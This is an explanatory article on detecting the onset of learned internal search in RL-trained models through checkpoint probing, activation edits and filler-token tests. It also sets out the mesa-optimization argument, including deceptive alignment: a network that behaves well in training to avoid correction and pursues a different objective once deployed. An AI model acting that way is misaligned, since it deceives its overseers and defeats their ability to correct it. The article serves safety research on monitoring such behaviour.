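# Monitoring Reinforcement Learning Runs for the Onset of Learned Internal Search

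## What learned internal search is and why it might appear during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer system acts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large AI models use RL heavily, and some safety researchers think it could teach a model to plan ahead internally, in a form that nobody can read. Monitoring for the onset of internal search means testing saved copies of a model during training to detect when such planning begins.

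### Models and training runs

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Starting with the input, each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Activations have no labels and change with every input. The weights stay fixed while the model answers and change only in training. A training run is the whole process of changing the weights, and developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, at intervals during the run.

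Pretraining first teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. RL fine-tuning then trains the model further, making outputs that earn more reward more likely. For example, the model might attempt a mathematics problem many times while a program checks the answers, and the update then reinforces whatever produced the correct ones. Most current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, training reinforces anything that helped produce a rewarded answer, whether in the written reasoning or in the activations.

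### What counts as internal search

Researchers use the puzzle game Sokoban to study planning because one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Suppose a robot on a grid must push a box onto a marked target, cannot pull, and has a pillar between the box and the target. The northern route around the pillar is short but runs along the outer wall. Once the box touches that wall, the robot can never move it away, because it would have to stand inside the wall to push the box back. The robot must therefore take the longer southern route.

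Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They count a system as planning only if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. Internal search is this kind of computation carried out in a network's activations. In the robot's case, the activations would have to represent both the northern and southern routes, encode that the northern one ends with a stuck box, and send the first push south because of that comparison.

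Older definitions also required the system to consult an explicit model of its environment. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) cast doubt on that requirement with a Sokoban agent that had no such model but solved considerably more levels when given extra computation time. Bush and colleagues drop the requirement and accept any method of predicting consequences.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition that separates having a plan from searching for one. A network has a plan if a simple classifier can read its future actions from the activations and if editing the activations changes those actions. To count as searching, it must also form several competing plans, evaluate each and choose the best. The distinction matters because Bush and colleagues concluded that the same kind of Sokoban network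 searches, while Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that drives behaviour but concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not explicitly compare alternatives.

The best-developed definition for language models is weaker still. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model engages in latent planning if it represents a future word or concept internally, and this representation both causes the model to produce that word or concept later and shapes the text before it. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" may represent *accountant* and for that reason write "an" instead of "a". They require these causal effects because a model's later output can be predictable from its activations even if it isn't planning. For example, a probe (a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations) could forecast far ahead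 what a network will output if all it does is print 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Latent planning is not enough for internal search, because a model can aim at one word without comparing it with any other.

### Three things that resemble it

A language model steering the robot could write, "North ends at the wall, so go south." This is search in the chain of thought, where a person or a monitoring program can read it. Models can search much further when they write out the steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a map of equal branches leading out from a centre and asked which first step led to a given end point, which requires tracing the whole branch. When models had to answer immediately, fine-tuned ones learned to trace at most five steps, and GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that the researchers could only test with examples in its prompt, managed seven. Models trained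 to write out the tracing learned to trace twenty steps in only twenty training updates.

Ordinary software can also do the searching. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program written by engineers tries out sequences of moves, records how they turn out and uses a neural network only to suggest which moves look promising. For the robot, this would be a loop that lists routes and uses the network to rate each one. Engineers know that the loop exists and what score it maximises. The two kinds of search can occur together, so a test for internal search has to switch the outside program off. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally runs its network inside a tree search, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined the network by itself and found it processing positions up to seven moves ahead, along more than one line of play.

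A large set of rules of thumb is the hardest thing to distinguish from internal search. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and RL, describes a heuristic as a domain-specific rule that works most of the time. A network that follows the rule "never push a box against a wall that has no target on it" will move the robot south without planning. With enough such rules, a network will appear to plan ahead on every puzzle that resembles those it trained on.

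Real networks mix rules and look-ahead, and the rules can override the look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected chess positions in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not. The look-ahead machinery was working normally, but the late layers favoured safe play. When the researchers shifted the activations against that preference, the network recovered the right move in 71.7% of cases. The third requirement, that plans guide action, needs its own test because a network can contain a correct plan and act on something else.

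### Why reward might favour search

RL fine-tuning doesn't explicitly require search, but traits can spread without being required. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy, in which traits that correlated with well-rewarded actions became more common over training and traits with a negative correlation became rarer. Search should therefore become more common when it correlates with reward.

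The standard answer comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training has a limited capacity to improve a network. They measure it in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate behaviours. Some of this capacity can go into tuning responses to particular puzzles, and some into building a search routine that runs afresh on every puzzle. Let *P* be the total, *N* the number of puzzle types that each need their own solution, and *f(x)* the cost of building a routine that contributes *x* bits whenever it runs. Each puzzle then benefits from

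$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. The tuning is spread over all *N* types, while the search applies in full to each. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that training supplies 1,000 bits and that a routine worth 50 bits costs 400. With two puzzle types, pure tuning gives each 500 bits and the mixture only 350, so memorised responses win. With ten types the figures are 100 and 110. With a hundred they are 10 and 56.

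Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One assumption, that every puzzle type is wholly distinct, overstates the advantage of search, because the rule about walls covers thousands of layouts. Their second argument does not need many puzzles. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for finding routes through mazes can have a shorter description than the list of turns for one long maze. Training could therefore produce a maze-solver even from a single maze.

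Search might also fail to appear, because it uses computation each time it runs and because training changes weights in small steps, keeping what helps immediately, while half of a search routine may not help at all. Xu and colleagues saw something like this second barrier. Their small network, trained from scratch, first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which scores no better than chance. It then either found the full procedure or memorised its training examples. However, they had deliberately trained each model on puzzles of a single depth, and they cite earlier work in which small networks that also saw easier puzzles learned to look at least fifteen steps ahead. Commercial RL runs are probably closer to that earlier work, since they mix easy and hard tasks. Neither experiment used RL, which Xu and colleagues avoided because RL setups usually let a model write its reasoning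 down.

Search also needs enough sequential computation, because where the box ends up after the fourth push depends on where it stood after the third. A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes activations through a fixed stack of layers for each token, and only the token it writes carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of operations that a design permits between two readable points. In a transformer, this chain grows with the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the length of the text. In recurrent designs, which carry activations forward from one token to the next, it grows in direct proportion to the length of the text. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the paper gives an upper limit of 11,662 elementary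 operations. That is far more than the number of planning steps anyone has observed, since a single planning step takes many operations. A recurrent design raises the limit, so the case for expecting internal search is stronger for such designs than for ordinary transformers.

### The mesa-optimization argument

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned more with what a network might search for than with search itself. They call a trained network that itself runs an optimisation process a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" taken from the Greek for "below". Their definition is narrower than that of internal search, because the network must look for options that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. This internal objective is the mesa-objective, and the one used in training, such as reward, is the base objective.

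1. **A trained network can be an optimizer.** In 2019 this was a conceptual point, backed by networks with planning built in. There is now empirical evidence of learned planning in small game-playing networks, but much less of an explicit objective. Garriga-Alonso, in *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk on testing for mesa-optimizers, guessed that such networks hold candidate plans together with evaluations of them. Taufeeque and colleagues, Garriga-Alonso among them, later looked for the evaluations in their Sokoban network and did not find them.
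2. **Varied tasks favour such networks.** This rests on the theoretical arguments about diversity and compression. It is open to experiment, and the results so far are mixed and come from small or artificial tasks.
3. **The network's objective may differ from the reward.** This step is conceptual. Training scores what a network does and has no direct access to its reasons. Suppose that every target in the robot's training puzzles happens to be red. "Push the box to the target" and "push the box to something red" then earn identical reward, and training cannot choose between them.
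4. **Search would make the network good at pursuing the wrong objective.** Give the robot a new warehouse with a blue target and a red drain cover. A robot with only memorised rules might blunder about. One that searches would find a clever route to the drain. This is a conceptual step too, and it assumes that search brings a coherent objective with it, which Hubinger and colleagues regard as reasonable but unproven.
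5. **The difference might stay hidden until training ends.** Suppose the robot faces five puzzles, that its weights can change only after the first two, and that reward is for deliveries to square A while its own objective is square B. If it goes to B at once, training corrects it and B gets one delivery. If it goes to A twice and then switches, B gets three. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires an objective that extends across weight updates, some model of the training process and an expectation that the threat of correction will end. They describe their work as speculative, and this is its most speculative part.

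### The proposal, and why it concerns onset

The proposal does not depend on all of that argument. A company developing one of the most capable models would test its own RL runs by comparing a series of checkpoints with a baseline, the checkpoint saved just before RL fine-tuning. Researchers would look for better performance when the model cannot write out its reasoning (its no-CoT ability), gains from extra internal computation that adds no new information, future actions that a probe can read from the activations, and predicted changes in behaviour when they edit those activations. Onset is the stretch of training over which such signs rise clearly above the baseline. An alarm would lead to closer study. If it held up, the company would have to decide whether to continue the run, change its tasks or rewards, return to an earlier checkpoint or notify someone outside the company.

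This section does not assume that search is harmful. A robot that searches for the right square is better at its task, and some researchers doubt that search is the right property to monitor.

Testing only the finished model provides no baseline for comparison, though it would cost less. Language models arrive at RL with abilities from earlier training, which is why Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies the pre-RL checkpoint in its own right. Testing a series of checkpoints also helps narrow down the cause. If signs of learned internal search appear between two checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in that interval are the first possible causes to investigate, and the developer can rerun the interval with changes.

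The mesa-optimization argument gives a further reason to monitor for search during training, though this reason is only as strong as that argument. Hubinger and colleagues expect a network to become competent at pursuing a proxy for the reward before its objective matches the reward properly, if it ever does. Training can correct the mismatch while it still lowers the reward. Once the network behaves well purely to avoid correction, its objective hardly affects its outputs, so training can do little to change the objective, which they describe as "crystallizing". Bad behaviour would then appear only after deployment, so early signs in the activations might be the last useful warning.

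Internal search may not have a sharp onset. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight models and seven RL algorithms, the weight changes responsible for nearly all of the improvement in reasoning follow an almost straight line through training. If internal search grew the same way, any alarm threshold would be partly arbitrary, though early checkpoints would help forecast later ones. But steady weight changes need not produce steady growth in an ability. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the networks that succeeded performed at chance until they learned the full procedure, and then reached perfect accuracy.

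## How planning was tracked as it emerged in a Sokoban-playing agent

The best-documented case of planning emerging during RL is a small network that learned to play Sokoban. Bush and colleagues read the network's future moves from its activations, edited those activations to change what it did, and tested whether extra computation helped it. They repeated the activation readings and the extra-computation test on about fifty checkpoints from early in training, so this is the closest thing to a full trial of the monitoring proposal.

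### An agent that does better when it waits

In this version of Sokoban, the agent moves around an 8 by 8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step, and the reward has no term for planning.

Arthur Guez and other researchers at DeepMind built the agent for *An investigation of model-free planning*. The main version of their recurrent network has three layers. Each layer holds a set of numbers for every square of the board and updates them mainly from the numbers at neighbouring squares. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, in passes called "ticks", which gives it nine layers' worth of computation. This could let a plan spread across the board, but the design includes no planning algorithm.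 After a billion steps of training on 900,000 levels, the agent solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 74% for a recurrent network without the board-shaped layers.

A high score could come from many rules of thumb, so the DeepMind researchers also tested whether the agent did better with extra time to compute. They replaced its first few actions with ones that did nothing, so the network kept running its ticks on the same board. Up to ten of these "thinking steps" raised its success by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which were levels that a weaker agent had failed ten times. A simpler recurrent network showed no gain.

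This early compute-scaling test did not by itself show what caused the gain. Extra ticks might let a search go deeper, but they might also just let the activations settle before the agent acts.

### Pacing to gain time

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained and released their own copy of the agent, with about 1.29 million weights. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond sixteen. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. They attribute this to RL having taught the agent to delay irreversible pushes until its plan was ready.

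Several observations support the idea that the agent circles to gain time to plan. Most of the circling began in the first five steps of a level, when a careless push does the most damage. When a circle began, the plan that a probe could read from the activations scored 51% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong predictions and missed ones, against 68% at comparable moments without circling. The plan then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. Six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least thirty steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents with a lower penalty for standing still than for moving. These agents stood still more, but the total time they spent circling and standing still hardly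 changed. A few circles were probably accidents, since the improvement during circles overlapped with the improvement at other times.

If a network has already learned to get extra computation by pacing, forcing it to wait helps less, so a compute-scaling test understates how much the network depends on that computation.

In the same researchers' training run, which lasted 2 billion steps, the gain from eight thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels, the gain grew a little until about 200 million steps and then held steady, but on medium levels it slowly declined. The researchers speculate that it declined because the agent got better at pacing when it needed to. A lab that tested only medium levels would have seen the gain shrink even though the network kept the ability, so a monitor needs harder test problems as the model improves.

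### Choosing what to look for

Bush and colleagues trained another copy for 250 million transitions, where a transition is one observation followed by one action. It solved 97.3% of unseen levels. Before they could probe for a plan, they had to guess what form it would take. What happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on the squares beside it, so they guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, using two concepts:

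- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

Both concepts describe what this agent will do, so nobody can label a square until the level is over. A probe that predicts the labels correctly at the start of a level must be picking up information about the agent's future behaviour.

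The researchers used very small probes, called 1x1 probes, so that the probes couldn't compute routes themselves. Each one reads the 32 activations at a single square in a single layer and applies one weight per activation for each of five possible answers, for a total of 160 parameters. For comparison, they trained baseline probes on the raw board. Since the agent never returns to most squares, a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting "never". They therefore used macro F1, which scores each of the five answers separately and takes the average. In the network's last layer, the 1x1 probes scored about 0.85 for the agent's movements and 0.87 for the boxes, compared with about 0.23 and 0.25 for the baseline probes.

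That baseline is weak because a single square of the raw board shows only what is there now. When the researchers gave the probes a 3 by 3 patch, the baseline improved considerably but still scored far lower. For the four directions of agent movement, it scored between 0.33 and 0.35, compared with about 0.87 for probes on the last layer.

The result depended heavily on the choice of concept. Bush and colleagues also tested a more obvious one, a timetable of the next action, the one after that and so on. The probes for it read a whole layer and had 64 times as many parameters, but they beat the baseline only slightly. Researchers who had tried nothing else might have concluded that the network barely represented its future. Bush and colleagues also trained an agent of the same design on Mini PacMan, a maze game, and at first found little sign of agent approach direction. After some experimentation,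 they found a version of the concept that worked, limited to the next sixteen steps. A negative result from a probe is therefore weak evidence that a network isn't planning.

### Watching the plan form

Running the probe on every square at once produced a map of arrows showing where the agent would push the boxes. Over successive ticks, the arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, often along several routes at the same time. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. In some levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, and then one of the routes changed. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

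These selected examples are the paper's main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. The evidence that plans improve with computation is more systematic. The researchers gave the network five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, and measured how well the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the match improved over the 15 ticks.

The researchers also built levels in which the tempting first push blocks a corridor, with another box and target at its far end. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with two-square corridors, but it needed three to do so with fourteen-square corridors. A search that works backward from the far end should take longer in a longer corridor, whereas the length would have no obvious reason to matter if the agent were following a simple rule such as "don't block corridors".

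### Changing the plan

To check whether the plans controlled behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In agent-shortcut levels, the agent could take either route to reach the boxes. In box-shortcut levels, it could push the last box to a target by either route. They drew 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to make 200.

Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then edited the activations while it played. At each square on the short route, they added the pattern the probe had learned to associate with "never", and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for the appropriate direction. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with patterns from random, untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

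| Layer edited | Agent shortcut, trained probe | Agent shortcut, random probe | Box shortcut, trained probe | Box shortcut, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one random probe to another, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points in the agent-shortcut levels. Disturbing the network can evidently be enough to push the agent off its usual path. The 56% success rate for box shortcuts in the first layer is less impressive than it would look without this control. The other results exceed the control by a wide margin.

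The result of a further experiment is harder to explain as disturbance. The researchers made 200 levels that the agent always failed unless it had extra steps to think. When they edited in part of the correct plan, the agent solved levels of this kind without the extra steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a tougher test on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. Their edits to the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success. Edits to the agent's own planned direction worked only 7.1% and 20.7% of the time by the same two measures. In most cases, the network formed a better plan and followed it as soon as they stopped editing. The plan for the boxes clearly drives behaviour, but the strength of the effect depends on the levels and the method of editing, so a lab would need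 to keep both the same when comparing checkpoints.

### The onset curve

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million transitions for the first 50 million of the 250 million used in training. They trained new probes for each checkpoint, because the concepts describe the agent's own future behaviour, which changes as it learns. They then recorded the probes' macro F1 and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when they made it wait five steps.

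With one point per checkpoint, the two measurements were strongly correlated. The agent benefited reliably from waiting only at checkpoints where its last layer represented the two concepts well. An appendix to the paper traces the separate signs:

- **Readable plans** emerged largely at the start of training, in all three layers. At 50 million transitions the probes still scored somewhat lower than on the finished agent, so the representations went on improving slowly.
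- **Plans that improve with computation** also appeared early. The researchers measured this as the rise in F1 between the first and the fifteenth tick of waiting.
- **Extra levels solved after waiting** appeared over the same period as the readable plans, and at a similar point to the improvement during waiting.

Planning therefore emerged mostly in the first fifth of the run, then improved slowly over a long stretch. The signs of it appeared at roughly the same time, and the researchers do not say which came first. They come closest when they remark that waiting helped reliably only once the plans were sufficiently well formed. If that holds elsewhere, probes might give slightly earlier warning than behaviour, but this experiment does not establish how much earlier.

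If the researchers had saved only ten checkpoints, evenly spaced over the run, two would have fallen in this window. They would probably still have found that the agent planned, but they could hardly have told when it started planning.

The curve needs careful interpretation because many abilities improve during training, so two of them can be correlated without one depending on the other. The link between improving plans and extra levels solved makes a coincidence less likely, but it is also a correlation. F1 could rise partly because the agent becomes more consistent, since an agent that moves almost at random early in training is hard to predict from any activations. The curve shows when plans became readable and when waiting began to help, but not when the plans began to control behaviour, because the researchers made their edits on the finished agent.

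They also examined agents with other architectures, and the results show why one test would not have been enough. An agent with one layer and nine ticks per move solved 84.9% of unseen levels. Five thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by only 0.8%, or about eight levels in a thousand, which a lab could easily dismiss as noise. Probes still found plans in this agent, and editing those plans changed its behaviour. A feedforward network can't use thinking steps at all, because it carries nothing over between moves. In one with 24 blocks of layers, the decoded plans for the boxes improved up to about the tenth block and those for the agent up to about the sixteenth, so whatever planning it did took place within a single pass.

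### How the network searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not compare alternatives. They based this partly on finding no stored value for each plan, and partly on finding that the benefit of thinking steps was unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

A team with several of the same members revised that conclusion a year later. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of what the weights of the same network do. The network's three layers contain 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Some of these channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the more distant future, so the network can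 plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

The algorithm they describe works roughly as follows:

1. **Starting.** Weights that read the board create short pieces of path at the boxes, the targets and the agent.
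2. **Extending.** Small blocks of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Paths tend to go straight and turn when they can't continue. These weights in effect encode the rules of movement.
3. **Stopping.** Walls and targets produce negative activation, which keeps a path from running through them.
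4. **Backtracking.** When a path reaches a dead end, negative activation spreads back along it and weakens the choice that led there. Another branch can then grow.
5. **Choosing.** When a box could go in more than one direction, the channels for those directions suppress each other until the strongest one wins.

To test the backtracking step, the researchers made the negative activation at dead ends positive. In their demonstration level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change kept the path from weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones, where negative activation also has other uses.

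On this account, the strength of a path's activation serves as its score, so the network has no separate score for each plan. That would explain why the earlier attempt to find stored values failed. If the account is right, the network forms competing plans, evaluates them and acts on the winner, which is enough to count as internal search.

*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides from a 2026 conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, calls the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer". The researchers also found a small difference between what the network favours and what training rewarded. The reward includes a penalty for every step, but the strength of a path in the network does not reflect its length. The network usually picks short paths anyway, because they connect to the target first. To separate a path's length from how soon it connects, the researchers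 started the network with two unfinished paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one.

This is a harmless, working example of a network whose internal objective differs from the reward. It is debatable whether the network fully meets the original definition, because Hubinger and colleagues required an explicitly represented objective, and here the "objective" is a pattern of activation strengths that emerges as the channels interact. The researchers call it analogous to a value function. Their analysis provides no evidence for or against the more speculative claim that a network might hide its objective from training.

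The explanation is also incomplete. It covers one network, and 21 of the channels have no clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues could not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. Although the network is small, the explanation was published six years after DeepMind published the design.

### A less tidy environment

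An agent almost has to plan to solve Sokoban. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a setting where an agent might manage without it. They extended Craftax, a survival game used as an RL benchmark, into a 96 by 96 world. The agent sees only its surroundings. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and whenever it dies it starts again in a new world.

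Their agent used a standard recurrent network with no board-shaped layers. A decoder could use the network's activations to predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy. The agent explored in loops from its starting point before settling into trips between food patches it had already found. The researchers had not expected this pattern, and it was not visible in the reward curve.

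Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the result as implicit planning, but the evidence is weaker than in Sokoban. An agent with regular habits is predictable whether or not it plans, and it can't get very far across the map in 50 steps. The study relied on decoding and made no edits to the agent's internal representations to show that the decoded future guides its choices. Those representations also didn't emerge entirely on their own, because the researchers added a training objective for tracking the agent's current position, which changed them considerably. The study does show that useful decoding is possible without a grid inside the network. On its own, a result like this would justify further investigation but not an alarm.

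### Why a language model is harder

The Sokoban researchers had four advantages, and a frontier language model offers none of them to the same degree.

The researchers knew roughly which concepts to look for, because every Sokoban plan is about where the agent and the boxes will go. They could also get the correct labels automatically from a recording of the game. A language model's plan might instead concern a rhyme, a proof, a change to a program or a way of persuading someone. Researchers can probe for a particular planned word, but they have no list of everything a model might plan about.

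The board also mapped directly onto the network, so the researchers knew which 32 numbers to read for each square. Bush and colleagues point out that they would have had to probe all of a layer's activations in a network without this layout. Positions in a language model correspond to tokens of text, and its design doesn't assign a position to each possible future state of a task.

Taufeeque and colleagues' network is also small. They compare its 1.28 million weights with the 124 million of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They could inspect all 96 channels by hand, and training new probes for fifty checkpoints was practical. Without a great deal of automation, the inspection would not scale to a frontier model, and running the full set of tests at every checkpoint probably wouldn't either.

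Finally, the agent had only one task, and its rules never changed, so F1 scores and counts of solved levels were roughly comparable across checkpoints. A frontier RL run mixes many kinds of task, and a model might begin to search in one of them long before the others. Averaging over all the tasks could hide the onset of search, and a change in the task mixture could be mistaken for it.

The Sokoban agent also began training with random weights, so any planning it did had to come from RL. In a language model, some of what a probe detects after a thousand updates may have been present before RL began.

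## Testing checkpoints for gains from extra internal computation

The easiest tests for internal search give a language model more computation before it answers and check whether it answers better, as with the thinking steps in Sokoban. Researchers can run these tests without knowing what the model's plans look like.

### The procedure

1. **Choose the problems.** The lab assembles problems with short answers and a wide range of difficulty. It keeps them out of the training data and uses the same ones throughout the run.
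2. **Forbid written reasoning.** The prompt tells the model to answer immediately. An answer that contains written reasoning counts as wrong.
3. **Vary the internal computation.** The model gets each problem once in plain form and once with something extra. This can be filler tokens (meaningless text such as "1 2 3 4" between the problem and the answer), further copies of the problem, or, in a model with recurrent depth, more loops through the same layers.
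4. **Record every answer.** The lab keeps the result for each problem in each condition, along with the problem's difficulty.
5. **Repeat at each checkpoint,** starting with the one saved just before RL.

Testing fifty checkpoints on 1,000 problems requires about 100,000 answers of a few tokens each, which is very little compute for a frontier developer.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ran the test on finished models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). He showed each model ten solved examples and asked for only the number. Where the developer's interface allowed it, he began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with the answer. Kimi K2.5, like some other models, reasons in a marked-off block before it replies, so *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) inserted an empty block to make the reasoning appear finished.

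### What the extra computation can do

In a transformer, each filler token passes through every layer, and at each layer it can draw on the activations of all the tokens before it. The activations at a filler token such as "17" can therefore hold intermediate results that the model uses when it produces the answer. Because the tester supplies the filler, the model can't encode information in the choice of filler tokens.

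Filler placed before the problem should be useless because tokens can't draw on later ones, as a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out. *Reading Between the Dots* confirmed this, finding that filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. A lab can therefore use filler before the problem as a control. If filler helps equally in both places, the gain probably comes from a change in how the model responds to the prompt.

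Filler tokens give a transformer more room to work in parallel but hardly lengthen its longest chain of sequential steps. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* shows how to estimate the length of that chain, building on the measure by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If a search needs ten dependent steps and the layers have room for six, a thousand filler tokens won't help. Extra loops lengthen the chain, so they test sequential search more directly. However, a network may perform badly with a number of loops it wasn't trained with, which could be the reason for a poor result.

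Repeating the problem adds tokens, but it also lets the model reread the beginning of the problem after seeing the end. A gain from repeats could therefore come from better reading alone.

### Calculating the gain

Let $A_{\text{extra}}(t)$ be the accuracy of checkpoint *t* with extra computation and $A_{\text{plain}}(t)$ its accuracy without. The gain is

$$G(t) = A_{\text{extra}}(t) - A_{\text{plain}}(t)$$

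and the onset signal is $G(t) - G(0)$, where $G(0)$ is the gain before the run. The subtraction is essential because a model can benefit from filler before RL has taught it to reason. The developers of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had not used RL to train them to write out a chain of thought, yet both gained from filler in *Reading Between the Dots*.

The following numbers are illustrative:

| Checkpoint | Plain accuracy | Accuracy with filler | Gain |
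|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 46% | 49% | 3 points |
| Checkpoint *t* | 50% | 58% | 8 points |

The onset signal is 5 points. Suppose first that the lab used 1,000 separate problems for each of the four accuracies. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* problems is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 1.58 points here. The signal combines four such measurements, so its standard error is

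$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. The 5-point signal is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 11% of the time.

Using the same 1,000 problems in all four cells helps a great deal, because most problems are either easy enough to solve both times or too hard to solve at all. These problems add no noise to the gain, which depends only on the problems where filler changes the result. If filler fixes a share *f* of the answers and spoils a share *s*, the gain is $f - s$ and its standard error is

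$$\sqrt{\frac{f + s - (f - s)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, before the run, filler fixes 80 answers and spoils 50, and that at checkpoint *t* it fixes 120 and spoils 40. The two gains are still 3 and 8 points, but their standard errors are now 1.1 and 1.2 points. If those errors are independent, the 5-point signal has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it is about 3.0 standard errors from zero. In practice, the lab should calculate the change in gain for each problem and use the standard error of the average change, which also accounts for any correlation between checkpoints.

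Without pairing, the lab would need about 3,600 problems per cell to do as well, or 14,400 answers instead of 4,000. Greenblatt's results show the same benefit from pairing in real data. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 6 points from filler on 907 problems. If the two conditions had used separate problems, this gain would have been about 2.5 standard errors. His paired test gave a p-value of 0.0000004, equivalent to about five standard errors.

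*G* also depends on how hard the problems are for the model, and more data won't fix this. Suppose that filler always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5. A checkpoint with a plain accuracy of 5% would gain 2.3 points, and a later one at 50% would gain 10. The onset signal would be almost 8 points even though filler's effect on the odds had not changed. The lab can guard against this by comparing odds as well as percentages, or comparing checkpoints on problems that each solves about equally often without filler.

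The lab should also fix the type and amount of filler beforehand. If it tried many versions at each checkpoint and reported the best, it would be selecting for lucky results.

### Filler and repeats in recent models

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, but leaves open whether it might help larger models. Greenblatt found that it does, and that the earliest model to show a measurable benefit was Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic released that model in March 2024, so the ability existed for well over a year before he reported it.

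On a set of mostly easy competition mathematics problems, Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it answered immediately. Accuracy rose to 51% with filler that counted to 300, 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text, or five copies of the problem, and to 50% with rows of dots. The wording of the prompt made little difference. Accuracy was 50.4% without the sentence explaining the filler and 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens". This makes it less likely that the model was just responding to a hint to try harder.

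Results for other models were less tidy. The table shows Greenblatt's results on generated arithmetic expressions containing six to eight whole numbers.

| Model | Plain | Ten copies of the problem | Filler counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
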